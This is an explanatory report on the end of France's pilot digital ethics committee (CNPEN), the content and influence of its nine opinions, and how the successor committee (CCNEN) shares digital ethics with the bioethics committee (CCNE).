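# The end of France's pilot digital ethics committee (CNPEN) and the committee that replaced it

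## The pilot committee and how it came to an end

From December 2019 to May 2024, France had a pilot committee on digital ethics, the Comité national pilote d'éthique du numérique (CNPEN), which worked under the national bioethics committee, the CCNE. A decree of 23 May 2024 replaced the pilot with the Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique (CCNEN), which is separate from the CCNE but relies on it for administration and money.

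Digital ethics here means reflection on the values at stake in digital science, digital technology and their uses, including artificial intelligence. These committees adopt opinions (*avis*), numbered texts that usually carry recommendations. They do not regulate, and ministers and members of Parliament may choose whether to follow the opinions. An opinion starts either from a referral, a request from an authority entitled to make one, or from a self-referral, when the committee takes up a question on its own initiative.

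### Why a bioethics committee took on digital technology

France created the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), which covers the life sciences and health, in 1983, after the birth of the first French baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. President François Mitterrand told its first members that science was moving faster than people and that their job was to do something about it. The CCNE has no decision-making power, but it has been an independent public institution since 2017, and the President of the Republic appoints its president. A 2011 law requires it to organise public debates before Parliament revises the bioethics laws. According to its *Rapport d’activité 2023-2024*, it had 45 members and had issued 146 opinions by December 2024.

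Computer scientists had wanted something similar for their own field for years. Max Dauchet recounts this history in *Pour une éthique du numérique* (Germain, Kirchner and Tessier, 2022), the pilot committee's own book. In 2010 two public research bodies, the CNRS and Inria (the national institute for digital science), each studied the question, and both concluded that digital research should follow a path modelled on that of the life sciences. This led in 2012 to a joint commission on research ethics, CERNA, which Dauchet chaired for six years and which copied its mission from the CCNE. He writes that it struggled at first to produce opinions because the subjects then had a smaller audience and were less clearly defined. It was also a commission for researchers, although inventions in this field pass from the laboratory into daily life almost at once. Dauchet came to think that public debate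 on digital technology needed a coordinating body as visible and legitimate as the CCNE was for the life sciences.

He found a willing listener in Jean-François Delfraissy, a professor of medicine who had become president of the CCNE in January 2017. Delfraissy recalls in the book's foreword that he brought people with digital expertise into the CCNE and put digital technology on the programme of the États généraux de la bioéthique, the 2018 national consultation. That October, a speaker at an Assemblée nationale hearing quoted the CCNE's view that the spread of digital technology through health care was major and irreversible.

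*Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, the report on AI strategy by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani, and Opinion 129, the CCNE's contribution to the revision of the bioethics law, both recommended a committee of this kind that year, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors. The founding press release, reprinted in the CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions*, quotes a passage in which the CCNE offered only to help set up a future committee that would specialise in digital questions as a whole. This wording already suggests a separate body rather than a merger.

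### The letter of July 2019

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe took up the offer in a letter of 15 July 2019. He set the pilot three tasks, and the CCNE's *Rapport d’activité 2021-2022* (2023) quotes them:

- to produce contributions on the ethical questions that digital sciences, technologies, uses and innovations raise in every part of society, from business to education;
- to help raise awareness of these questions and train people in them;
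- to help put in place whatever its own continuation would require.

The third task was unusual because it required a pilot committee to prepare for a permanent one. Accounts differ on how settled the permanent committee was. According to the press release of 2 December 2019, the pilot would give the president of the CCNE a review of its activities in early 2021, and the CCNE would then recommend what form a "possible" permanent committee should take. Germain and colleagues, writing after two years of work, stated more firmly that the Prime Minister had asked them to lay the groundwork for a national committee similar to the CCNE. The third task fits their account better, but it did not commit the government to creating a permanent committee.

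Philippe also referred three first subjects to the committee. On autonomous vehicles, it was to examine the tension between automation and human control, and how manufacturer, insurer and user share responsibility. On chatbots, which in 2019 mostly meant the assistants in telephones and smart speakers, it was to consider what happens to the data they collect and how far they can be used to influence people. The referral on AI in medical diagnosis concerned, among other things, the risks of not following an algorithm's advice. Medical diagnosis fell within the CCNE's remit as much as the pilot committee's, so members of both worked on it together.

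### Members, meetings and means

The committee held its first plenary on 4 December 2019, as Le Quotidien du Médecin announced that week. Claude Kirchner, a computer scientist and emeritus research director at Inria, directed it, and Catherine Tessier later served as his deputy. Sources differ on its size. The founding press release gives about 30 people, the CCNE's *Rapport d’activité 2019-2020* (2021) gives 27, and the two later activity reports give 26. The members included digital specialists from universities and companies, philosophers, doctors, lawyers and former members of CERNA, and all were unpaid. Five of them, including Delfraissy and Kirchner, also sat on the CCNE at some point.

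The pilot borrowed its procedure from the CCNE. As the CNPEN described it, each referral or self-referral went to a working group, which drafted the opinion and could bring in outsiders. The full committee then debated the drafts at its monthly plenary. For more pressing matters, it could issue a press release or a short "watch bulletin". It also tried consulting the public, and its call for contributions on chatbots drew more than 120 replies. It adopted its rules of procedure in November 2020, almost a year after it first met.

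The pilot committee had few resources. It had two offices in the CCNE's building on the rue de Bellechasse in Paris, help from the CCNE's administrative team, and a budget line inside the CCNE's allocation. For part of its life, it also had a full-time drafter. Inria lent the first from June 2020 to the end of 2021, and the next contract began only in late September 2022. The CCNE lists nobody in the post for the nine months between, when the volunteers were preparing at least four opinions. The pilot's rooms, staff and money all came through the CCNE or Inria, so it was cheap to run but had no resources of its own to continue with.

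### Eighteen months that became four and a half years

The pilot was meant to deliver its conclusions within 18 months. In a closing note to the CCNE's 2023–2024 report, Kirchner attributes the overrun to circumstances, particularly the Covid-19 pandemic.

The pandemic disrupted the committee's programme. The first French lockdown began little more than three months after the first plenary, and the committee turned to the digital issues raised by the crisis. It published three watch bulletins by July 2020 and answered a request from the ministers for health and digital affairs about tools for tracing infections. The opinions on the three original referrals were delayed. The CCNE was still expecting them in early 2021, but the pilot committee adopted the one on chatbots in September 2021, and the two committees did not approve the one on medical diagnosis until November 2022.

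But the pandemic explains only part of the delay. The end of the pilot depended on a proposal for a permanent body, which the CNPEN gave Delfraissy on time, in May 2021, about 17 months after its first meeting. President Emmanuel Macron made an announcement 22 months later, and the decree followed 14 months after that. The proposal was by then with the people who had to decide on it, and the CCNE's activity reports do not explain why they took so long. Delfraissy, who was to take proposals to the Prime Minister, also chaired the government's scientific council on Covid-19 until the end of July 2022, which may have contributed to the delay.

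The pilot committee had little legal basis. The CCNE's missions are set out in statute, whereas the pilot rested on a letter from the Prime Minister and was hosted by the CCNE. As far as the activity reports show, there was no decree before May 2024 and no formal text extending the experiment beyond its 18 months. The pilot seems simply to have carried on. Kirchner notes that its membership hardly changed from start to finish, although half the CCNE's seats come up for renewal every 18 months. If this account is right, the government had no legal obligation to continue the pilot or to replace it.

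### Two designs for a permanent body

In spring 2021, the pilot committee's future was still undecided. According to the last page of the CCNE's report for 2019–2020, which its members approved that April, the CCNE would have to propose to the Prime Minister either an autonomous structure or the pilot's integration into a larger national ethics committee covering several themes. The CNPEN had already raised a similar idea to the second option in a presentation of February 2020. It argued that sharing skills, know-how and resources benefited both committees, and asked how France might organise a "global thinking on ethics" that would include health, digital technology and the environment.

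The pilot's members favoured a dedicated committee. In the manifesto that closes the 2022 book, they described the creation of a national advisory committee for digital ethics as urgent and its independence as essential. Their proposed name for it, *Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique et de l'intelligence artificielle*, explicitly included artificial intelligence. Their proposed programme, which the CCNE reproduces, included digital technology in the courts, social networks, remote work, cybersecurity and brain–computer interfaces. The committee would respond quickly to events and also run working groups lasting two or three years.

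The disagreement, so far as there was one, was largely about whether digital ethics is a field of its own or bioethics applied to new objects. Bioethics has long worked from four principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. In the pilot committee's book, Raja Chatila asks whether digital ethics can use the same principles, while Christine Froidevaux and Gilles Adda look for what distinguishes it from bioethics. Gilles Dowek finds a particular complication in digital ethics, because it involves tensions between human moral values and the values found in a programmed object.

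A more practical argument for a separate digital committee is that two of the original three referrals, on vehicles and on chatbots in general, went well beyond the life sciences and health. The third, on algorithms that read scans, was a reason to keep the two committees connected, because it required both computer scientists and doctors. The committees also went on to work jointly on health data platforms. Delfraissy's position reflected both points, since he described a specific reflection on digital ethics, linked to the CCNE's, as an asset. That is roughly an argument for two committees that stay in touch, which is close to what France ended up with.

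Parliament, meanwhile, was revising the bioethics law, and the version it adopted on 2 August 2021 widened the CCNE's remit. Until then the CCNE had dealt with ethical problems arising from progress in biology, medicine and health. The new law added the consequences for health of progress "in any other field", and the CCNE gives the development of artificial intelligence as an example. The remit now clearly included digital questions, but only where they affect health, so it would cover a chatbot that misleads patients about their treatment but not one that misleads voters. Only the pilot committee covered the large area that remained, and its authority to do so came from a letter.

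### From the announcement to the decree

On 9 March 2023, at the Institut de France, Macron announced during the celebrations for the CCNE's fortieth anniversary that he wanted the pilot's missions to become permanent. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the committee would become independent of the CCNE and would look at the effects of digital technology outside health. This in effect ended the idea of one large ethics committee with a digital branch. Deputies then heard at an Assemblée nationale hearing on the CCNE's future that the new committee, whose title still included artificial intelligence, would be one of the issues of the coming months.

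The decree that closed the pilot committee came 14 months after the announcement. In that time the committee issued four of its nine opinions, a faster rate than before. One was on generative AI. Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital affairs, requested it in February 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the committee delivered it in June.

The decree came on 23 May 2024. In a press release of 27 May 2024, the CCNE welcomed a new and independent advisory institution at the end of the pilot period. The name no longer included artificial intelligence, but the CCNE (2024) gave it as an example of the innovations that the successor would study.

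The pilot's mandate ended with the decree, although Kirchner says that many members carried on until that day "and even a little longer". At the end of 2024, the new committee still had no president or members. The CCNE wrote that the committee's creation was far behind schedule and now urgent, and hoped it would start work in the first quarter of 2025. The CCNEN (2025) named its members in a release published in September 2025, almost 16 months after the decree.

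## What the pilot's nine opinions achieved

The pilot committee adopted nine opinions, two of them jointly with the CCNE. Some of its proposals resemble later law, but there is little evidence that an opinion changed a decision, and most of that evidence comes from the people who ran the committees.

| No. | Subject | Adopted | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Digital tools for ending the Covid-19 lockdown | 2020 (requested on 30 April) | Referral from the ministers for health and digital affairs |
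| 2 | Autonomous vehicles | 20 May 2021 | Referral from the Prime Minister |
| 3 | Chatbots | 15 September 2021 | Referral from the Prime Minister |
| 4 | AI in medical diagnosis | 24 November 2022 | Referral from the Prime Minister; joint (CCNE Opinion 141) |
| 5 | Health data platforms | 28 February 2023 | Self-referral; joint (CCNE Opinion 143) |
| 6 | Retroactive name changes in digital scientific documents | 26 June 2023 | Referral from Inria |
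| 7 | Generative AI | 30 June 2023 | Referral from the minister for digital affairs |
| 8 | Facial, posture and behavioural recognition | 20 November 2023 | Self-referral |
| 9 | Metaverses | 29 February 2024 | Not stated in the CCNE's summary |

The CNPEN's three Covid-19 bulletins of 2020 fall outside this series.

The government asked for at least five of the nine opinions and had the power to act on them.

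Opinion 6 differs because Inria, which requested it, can change some of its own practices without waiting for a law. Inria asked the committee what to do when scientists who have changed their name want the new name on their old publications. According to the CCNE, the committee weighed people's control over their own identity against the authenticity of the scientific record. The committee also warned that nobody can guarantee that every copy will be changed or that the change will be invisible, and that a visible change may put a person's privacy or safety at risk.

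The committee made seven recommendations. Some depend on neutral digital identifiers, which would display a scientist's chosen name whenever someone consults a document, and these needed further technical study. Others could start at once, such as always archiving the original version. The CCNE does not report whether Inria carried out any of them, although this would be fairly easy to check.

### The committees' own assessment, and use by others

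In the CCNE's activity report for 2023–2024, Kirchner reviews Opinions 5 to 9 and their impact. He mostly describes the importance of the subject or the quality of the work, saying, for example, that Opinion 5 was eagerly awaited and that Opinion 9 is well documented. He names a use outside the committee only for Opinion 7, on generative AI, and Opinion 8, on recognition technologies.

Delfraissy writes in the same report that measuring the impact of a body like the CCNE is always complicated. His examples of success all come from the CCNE's own opinions, such as Opinion 126, on opening assisted reproduction to female couples and single women. He attributes their impact largely to national debates, and to the help opinions give members of Parliament when they write and vote on laws.

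The pilot committee had fewer opportunities to influence French law than the CCNE, whose opinions feed into the periodic revision of the bioethics law. France has no equivalent cycle for digital technology, and the most important AI law of the period was being negotiated in Brussels.

Kirchner's best example of use by another institution comes from medicine. He writes that Opinion 7 was central to the thinking behind *Systèmes d'IA générative en santé*, a report that the Académie nationale de médecine adopted on 5 March 2024 by 70 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The vote made the report an official position of the academy, but it does not show how much the report owes to Opinion 7. If members of the pilot committee helped to draft the report, they may have brought their own ideas with them, which would be weaker evidence of the opinion's influence than doctors finding it useful independently.

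The pilot's former members have kept its work in circulation. Raja Chatila, one of the three rapporteurs who led the drafting of Opinion 7, was still presenting its recommendations in slides more than two years after the committee adopted it (Chatila, 2025). The committee also had all its opinions translated into English, though the English edition of Opinion 8 dates from February 2025, more than a year after the French one.

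Neither Kirchner nor Delfraissy cites an independent evaluation of the pilot. Without one, it is hard to know whether ministers used the opinions, whether companies changed any products because of them, or whether ministers and companies would have made the same decisions anyway. An evaluator could compare drafts of a law from before and after an opinion, or ask officials what they had read and when. Opinions 7 and 8 allow a partial check, because lawmakers were acting on the subjects of both at the time.

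### Opinion 7: generative AI

The committee answered Barrot's request in a little over four months, a record time according to the CNPEN's press release. It had a head start because it could extend the reasoning about responsibility in its opinion on chatbots to the new language models. The best argument for the pilot's usefulness is probably that its experts were already working on the subject when ChatGPT appeared, and this argument holds whether or not anyone followed the committee's advice.

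The working group heard seven people from the government, the public computing body GENCI, Google and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. None of them represented a consumer group, a trade union or a rights organisation.

The CNPEN's *Systèmes d'intelligence artificielle générative* (2023) starts its argument from how language models work. A model splits text into fragments called tokens and learns which ones tend to occur in similar contexts. In the committee's view, it therefore produces language without understanding it. Users still tend to credit the model with knowledge, feelings and moral qualities, even when they know it is a machine. Because a machine cannot answer for what it produces, readers need a way to tell where a text came from, and people or companies have to take responsibility for it.

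The committee drew 22 recommendations from this analysis, ten on design and research and twelve on governance. The most far-reaching concerned the EU's draft AI Act, which sorted AI systems by risk and placed strict requirements on the high-risk ones. The committee wanted the high-risk category to include all generative AI systems and any foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) on the market. It made an exception for models released openly under a non-commercial licence, but their designers would still have duties of transparency and evaluation.

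The AI Act that the EU adopted in June 2024 differs from the committee's approach. It classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as in recruitment, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". Some open-source models have lighter duties, but the Act does not use the committee's test of whether the licence is non-commercial.

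The committee did not originate the high-risk proposal either. As the CNPEN noted, the European Parliament had already put foundation models in the high-risk part of its version, which it voted on earlier that June. In November 2023 the French government took the opposite position, joining Germany and Italy in arguing for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. The government had asked for the committee's opinion but does not seem to have been persuaded by it on this point.

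The committee had also softened its message by then. It described high-risk treatment as "necessary" in the opinion, but wrote in the press release only that it "tends to" see these models and systems as high-risk. The CCNE's later summary repeats the weaker wording.

The final law came closer to the committee's position on watermarks, hidden signals that let software recognise a text or image as machine-made. The committee wanted the designers of foundation models to build them in and regulation to make them compulsory. It admitted that watermarks might fail, and that researchers still had to resolve a conflict between making them hard to remove and letting software detect them without depending on the details of one company's model.

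Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. This is close to what the committee proposed. But the European Parliament and others were already calling for AI-generated content to be labelled, so the similarity is not evidence that the committee influenced the Act.

The committee wanted both the providers of foundation models and the companies that deploy applications built on them to be legally responsible. It wanted moral responsibility to extend to designers and developers as well. The opinion acknowledged that two European directives were already under discussion. The EU adopted one in 2024, extending liability for defective products to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew the other, which dealt specifically with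 AI. The EU therefore did part of what the committee wanted, but through a proposal from September 2022, five months before Barrot's request.

The committee also asked for a metric of generative AI's environmental impact and for more openness from designers. It argued that the metric should cover the impact of manufacturing the infrastructure, training the model and answering each additional query. It cited a comparison of ten foundation models by Stanford researchers, which found that providers did not report energy use and emissions consistently.

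Under the AI Act, many providers of general-purpose models must document their known or estimated energy consumption. This covers only part of what the committee wanted, and the documentation is for regulators, so providers don't have to publish it. In France, the standards body AFNOR published a voluntary guide to measuring and reducing AI's environmental impact in June 2024. Both steps move toward what the committee wanted, but its opinion cites earlier French and international work on the problem, so the idea already had other supporters.

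The first governance recommendation was for a "sovereign" body, called "AI, Science and Society", to do research and training on the ethics of AI. In January 2025 the government announced INESIA, a national institute that brings existing public bodies together to work on AI evaluation and security. Its work overlaps with the committee's concerns about testing models, but it is not a centre for research and teaching on ethics. Neither is the CCNEN, whose job is to advise.

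### Opinion 8: recognition technologies and the Paris Olympics

Kirchner suggests that Opinion 8 may have helped people to step back and analyse the security measures under consideration for the Paris Olympics. However, it came too late to affect the main decision. Parliament's law for the Games, cited in a later Assemblée nationale bill as law 2023-380, dates from 19 May 2023. The committee took up the subject on 2 April 2021 and aimed to finish by the end of that year, but it adopted the opinion, unanimously, on 20 November 2023, six months after the law. The CNPEN (2024) announced the opinion's publication on 29 January 2024.

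According to the CNPEN's *Ethical issues of facial, posture and behavioural recognition technologies* (2023), article 10 of the law allowed software to analyse images from surveillance cameras and aircraft as an experiment until 31 March 2025. The software could flag things like abandoned parcels, weapons or crowd movements, but it could not use facial recognition or biometric data, or identify people. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws comply with the constitution, accepted these safeguards two days before the law's official date.

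The committee had commented on cameras in public places before the law, but mostly on vocabulary. It objected to calling the cameras "intelligent" or "augmented" in its comments on a draft position, *Projet de position relative aux conditions de déploiement des caméras dites « intelligentes »* (2022). It preferred "automated video analysis system", because the software assists a human operator and the camera only records. It also argued that the French term *vidéoprotection* implies a benefit that nobody has demonstrated. The wording affects the debate, but these comments could not replace an opinion on whether and when to use the technology.

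The opinion came out in time to inform the use of the software at the Games in summer 2024, or the decision on whether to continue afterwards. Among its 19 recommendations, the committee called for every trial to have an independent audit and a written protocol setting out its aims, assumptions and duration. It also asked authorities not to call an ordinary deployment "experimental" unless it had a clear scientific or legal framework. It based this on a finding by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that authorities sometimes run an experiment to make a reform easier to accept. But the law already provided for an evaluation, human control and oversight by the data protection authority, the CNIL, so these safeguards cannot be credited to the opinion.

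Some of the sharpest criticism came while the committee was still consulting the public on facial recognition. It had sorted the technology into three uses: authentication, which checks that people are who they claim to be; identification, which picks somebody out of a crowd; and categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as emotion or ethnic origin. Some contributors thought the questions were loaded. One asked whether the committee was trying to "legitimise" facial recognition with trivial examples, and another called its proposal "indecent". The CNPEN printed these complaints in an appendix; they were about the questionnaire, not the final opinion. By the committee's own summary, most of those who answered the second part of the questionnaire opposed a ban or a moratorium.

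The committee replied, in effect, that it did not want to take sides. It wrote in the foreword that the opinion "aims to enlighten, not judge", and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, one of the two rapporteurs, told the press that it neither condemned nor glorified the technology. Its working group had heard from a wider range of people than the generative AI group had, including the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, the interior ministry, transport operators and technology companies. The committee concluded that each use needs its own assessment, because the same technology can unlock a phone or track people through a city without their knowledge.

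A weakness of this approach is that none of the 19 recommendations calls for a ban on any particular use, though people who fear mass surveillance want to know which uses to forbid. A later bill in the Assemblée nationale, for example, presents the 2023 law as a step towards mass surveillance and warns that facial recognition could follow. The committee was reluctant to recommend a general ban or moratorium on research because it would also affect harmless work, such as software that recognises objects. That is a reason not to ban research, but it does not show that the police should be free to use the technology in public places. The AI Act goes further. It prohibits the police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and prohibits most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

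## How the 2024 decree divides digital ethics between two committees

The pilot committee wrote its nine opinions on the authority of a letter from the Prime Minister. Decree 2024-463 of 23 May 2024 gave its successor, the CCNEN, a firmer legal basis and a fixed membership, but left its remit overlapping with that of the CCNE, the bioethics committee. The CCNEN may consider any digital subject, including digital health, and the CCNE may consider digital technology wherever it affects people's health, so both may consider AI in medicine.

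### Mission, referrals and management

The CCNEN's mission is to contribute to reflection on the ethical issues raised by advances in digital science, technology, uses and innovation. The press release *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (CCNE du Numérique, 2024), published under the committee's original name four days after the decree, gives social, economic, environmental, individual and educational effects as examples of what the committee should study. Besides adopting opinions, the committee can publish reference documents, run awareness campaigns, lead public debates and contribute to international work.

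The President of the Republic, members of the government, higher education institutions and foundations that the state recognises as serving the public interest can refer questions to the digital ethics committee, which can also refer questions to itself. The CCNE has similar rules. Under *Article R1412-4 of the French Public Health Code* (French Business Law), it takes referrals from the President, ministers, the presidents of both houses of Parliament, and institutions that work mainly in research, technological development or health. It may also consider questions from anyone else. Self-referral is probably the most useful protection for both committees, because a government cannot avoid advice on police software, for example, simply by not asking for it.

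According to the press release, the CCNEN will work in full independence. Debaets, Palma-Amalric and colleagues write in *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés. Actualités de l’année 2024*, a legal review of France's independent authorities, that the CCNEN sits under the Prime Minister and depends on the CCNE for its administrative and financial management. In May 2024 the CCNE promised the new committee administrative, technical and logistical support, and the two committees share premises.

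This attachment gives the CCNE no say over what the CCNEN writes, but it leaves the CCNEN without a visible budget. An annex to the 2026 budget bill, *Liste des commissions et instances consultatives ou délibératives* (Gouvernement français), lists the CCNEN's running costs for 2024 as zero because the CCNE was covering its small expenses. The CCNEN had not started work at that point, so the figure gives little indication of its costs since then.

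### Who chooses the members

The committee has a president and 20 members, all serving three-year terms that can be renewed once. The decree requires equal numbers of men and women, and the first members appointed were ten men and ten women. The *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (Journal officiel, 2025) shows who proposed each member.

| Seats | Who proposes | Who appoints |
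|---|---|---|
| President | No separate proposer | President of the Republic |
| 7 | The ministers for digital affairs, internal security, research, labour, health, culture and education | Prime Minister |
| 6 | Académie des sciences, Académie des technologies, Inria, CNRS, France Universités, Conférence des grandes écoles | Prime Minister |
| 3 | The CCNE, the CNIL and the digital council (CNNum) | Prime Minister |
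| 2 | The economic, social and environmental council (CESE) and the rights defender | Prime Minister |
| 1 | No separate proposer | Vice-president of the Conseil d'État |
| 1 | No separate proposer | First president of the Cour de cassation |

Ministers propose seven of the 20 members and the head of state chooses the president, so the executive directly chooses eight of the 21 people. It also has indirect influence because it appoints the heads of Inria and the CNRS. However, the academies and the two high courts (including the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases) have no obvious reason to choose people who suit the government.

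The Prime Minister also appoints the CCNE's members, in some cases on a minister's proposal (*Décret du 14 mai 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique*, Journal officiel, 2025). The health ministry prepared this appointment decree, whereas the economy ministry, whose job includes promoting the digital industry, prepared the CCNEN's. When the CCNEN (2025) announced its president's appointment, he described digital ethics as a source of trust, social cohesion and competitiveness. None of this is a sign of pressure on the committee, but its first opinions on French technology companies will be a better test of its independence than the list of seats.

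Civil society has the fewest seats on the committee, with two. The CESE, an assembly of unions, employers and associations, proposes someone who knows business, industry and the world of work. The rights defender, France's ombudsman, proposes someone who has worked to protect people's rights in the digital sphere. By comparison, six of the CCNE's 45 members have represented associations since the 2021 bioethics law.

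### A permanent committee with a five-year life

The decree creates the CCNEN for five years, according to the CCNE's activity report for 2023–2024, so the committee will lapse in May 2029 unless the government renews it. The same report describes the decree as laying the foundations of a "pérenne", or lasting, structure.

The limit comes from Decree 2006-672 of 8 June 2006, which governs France's consultative administrative commissions. Its provisions are now part of the code on relations between the public and the administration. The government can create such a commission by decree for five years at most, and must first check that the commission meets a need and that no existing commission could do the same work. The 2012 decree that gave the CNNum a new remit and membership also cites the 2006 decree.

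So the five-year limit does not show that the government had doubts about digital ethics in particular. Renewal is also common. The French government's annex lists 318 consultative or deliberative bodies, and in June 2024 the government renewed two of them by decree, including one that advises on equipment capable of invading people's privacy. It created another, on goods with both civil and military uses, in 2010 and was still extending it in 2020.

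A body can also continue to exist legally while doing no work. The annex cites the Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, an employment policy council that did not meet in 2024. The government had sent it no questions and had not replaced its chair. In that situation, the CCNEN could choose its own questions, but it would still need the executive to appoint a president and most of its members.

The 18 members whom the Prime Minister appointed in September 2025 will finish their first terms in September 2028, about eight months before the committee is due to lapse. A full second term would run until 2031. Unless the government decides on renewal early, it will have to reappoint or replace most of the committee without knowing whether the committee will still exist a year later.

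The CCNE has no such deadline, because it exists under a statute in the public health code. The main difference in the two committees' protection is that Parliament would have to change the law to abolish the CCNE, while the government could end the CCNEN with another decree or by letting the current one expire. Neither committee is on the official list of independent administrative authorities, which dates from a law of January 2017. Debaets and colleagues include the CCNE in their review among the bodies that describe themselves as independent but are not on the list.

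### Where the two remits overlap

Since the 2021 bioethics law, the CCNE's remit has covered digital technology where it affects health. The decree defines the CCNEN's remit by the kind of technology, with no exception for health, so a system that reads medical scans falls within both committees' remits.

The government seems to have expected this overlap, since the health minister and the president of the CCNE each propose a member of the CCNEN. According to Debaets and colleagues, the decree also allows the two committees to meet as a single college when a subject of common interest justifies it and both presidents agree.

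The pilot committee and the CCNE had already used another method for two opinions. For each opinion, they set up a joint working group of volunteers from both committees, with one rapporteur from each. The group heard experts and wrote a single text. Each committee then examined the text and voted on it in its own plenary, and the opinion received a number in both committees' series.

The first joint opinion from the CCNE and CNPEN (2023), Opinion 141/4 on AI in medical diagnosis, contains seven points of vigilance and 16 recommendations. According to *Substitution humaine, risque de sélection, accès économique* (Le Quotidien du Médecin), it was adopted unanimously. The concerns it covers include machines replacing people and unequal access to the technology for economic reasons. Doctors and computer scientists would both need to understand these concerns to give useful advice.

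The CCNE approved Opinion 143/5, about health data platforms, on 16 February 2023, and the pilot committee approved it on 28 February. The two committees had chosen this subject themselves, so the method worked for a self-referral as well as for a question from the government.

When the two committees vote separately on a joint text, each can veto it. If they voted as a single college and decided by simple majority, the CCNE's 45 members would outnumber the CCNEN's 21. Separate voting, the older method, is slower but protects the smaller committee better. Its weak point is disagreement, because neither of the pilot's joint opinions shows what would happen if one plenary approved a text and the other rejected it.

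### AI in the 2026 États généraux and Opinion 153

The CCNE has a regular way to bring its share of digital ethics into legislation. The 2021 law already regulates AI by requiring health professionals to inform patients when they use a medical device with algorithmic processing for prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It also requires the CCNE to hold États généraux de la bioéthique at least every five years, even if no bill is planned. Parliament's scientific office made AI in health one of the six subjects of its review of the law, *L’évaluation de l’application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (OPECST, 2026).

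The CCNE (2026) devoted one of the 2026 consultation's ten themes to digital technology, AI and health. According to the CCNE's *Rapport de synthèse* (2026), this theme drew 2,151 participants to 30 regional meetings and led to 22 hearings with associations, schools of thought, learned societies and institutions.

Participants generally welcomed AI as an aid to diagnosis, provided humans keep strict control of medical decisions. Their most widespread fear was that care would lose its human contact. Many had reservations about mental health chatbots, and secondary school pupils who had already used them had the strongest. Most participants also thought digital tools were widening health inequalities, although some hoped the tools would help areas with few doctors. Some wanted rapid adoption, while others wanted strict precaution. In the hearings, one institution asked for a right to a medical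 decision made without AI.

These results do not measure public opinion because, as the CCNE warned, the participants were not a representative sample. The citizens' committee of 30 people drawn by lot might have given a more considered view, but it worked on genetic testing and restraint in medicine. The CCNE also stressed that the report does not set out its own position. Yet the chapter on AI includes the claim that refusing these technologies because of their risks would be unethical, since they already benefit patients, so it is not purely a record of what people said.

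According to the same chapter, the two committees treat digital health subjects jointly. In the consultation itself, their roles were unequal. The CCNEN organised several debates, and the CCNE heard it twice, along with other institutions. The CCNEN argued that doctors should remain in charge of how they use AI, with proper training and responsibility clearly divided between doctors and developers. But a group under a former CCNE member wrote the report at the CCNE's request, and only the CCNE's plenary reviewed it, on 4 June 2026. This process was closer to consulting the CCNEN than to issuing a joint opinion, which involves two votes.

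The consultation also covered subjects outside medicine. In workshops that a regional ethics centre and the CNIL ran for people aged 10 to 25, participants talked about disinformation, cyberbullying and opaque recommendation algorithms. They discussed these subjects in terms of their effects on mental health, but the subjects are also central to digital ethics. The roadmap for the CCNEN in the CCNE's activity report includes social networks and the effects of digital technology on young people.

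At an Assemblée nationale hearing in June 2026, deputies heard that the CCNE would follow the report with an opinion in November that would take positions and serve as a "compass" for Parliament. The CCNE published this opinion in December as Opinion 153, *Questions de bioéthique pour les générations futures*. It issued the opinion alone, unlike its joint opinions with the pilot committee.

The CCNE's presentation of the opinion, *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (CCNE), lists AI among the scientific advances whose uses and accessibility raise ethical questions. It also lists AI and other digital tools among the factors that influence the health of present and future generations, along with climate, the environment, food and financial constraints. The CCNE wants France to assess the risks of such factors and invest more in prevention.

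This second role could widen the overlap considerably. If AI affects health the way food and climate do, the CCNE can take up companion chatbots, social media feeds or automation at work, even when these have no connection to a hospital. The 2021 law permits this, but it would bring the CCNE into subjects the government created the CCNEN to cover.

### One committee or two

The CCNE itself had favoured a specialised committee, alongside a national platform to coordinate ethical issues in health, according to *Le CCNE se méfie de l’intelligence artificielle* (Le Quotidien du Médecin). Debaets and colleagues likewise see the creation of the CCNEN as a way to strengthen expertise by field. The programme of the États généraux supports this view, since digital technology was one of its ten themes and was covered only in relation to health. A single committee would have to divide its time between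 questions about courts, schools or elections and those about assisted reproduction and organ donation.

The arguments for a single committee have also grown stronger. In his foreword to the 2026 report, Delfraissy writes that bioethics must widen its scope to human life as a whole and to the planet. Both committees now deal with the environment, since the CCNE's report discusses data centres' energy use and the CCNEN's mission includes environmental effects. They may therefore hear the same experts and give ministers different advice. A merged committee could also have the CCNE's statutory protection, and digital ethics would no longer depend on a renewal every five years.

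Parliament could give the CCNEN a statute of its own without merging it with another body. The duplication also looks manageable, because the committees share an office and have already written opinions together. Keeping them separate seems better, as long as they use the joint procedure for subjects that clearly belong to both. Opinion 153 is a reason for some concern, because the CCNE issued it alone, and it is the advice on AI and health that Parliament will have when it revises the bioethics law.

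The CCNE's wider reach could also be used as an argument against renewing the CCNEN in 2029. Anyone who wanted to save money by letting the committee lapse could cite the 2006 rule against creating a commission for work an existing one could do. Supporters of the CCNEN could reply that the CCNE still has no authority over digital questions unrelated to health, such as the use of algorithms in the courts. That reply will be more persuasive if the CCNEN has published opinions on such questions by then.

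## What continued after the pilot, and what was interrupted

By early December 2026 the CCNEN appeared to have published only one numbered opinion, on brain–computer interfaces, which it wrote with the CCNE. The opinion came two years after the pilot committee's last one. For more than 15 months of that time, France's digital ethics committee formally existed but had no members.

| Date | Event |
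|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | The pilot committee adopts its last opinion, on metaverses |
| 23 May 2024 | The decree creates the CCNEN and ends the pilot's mandate |
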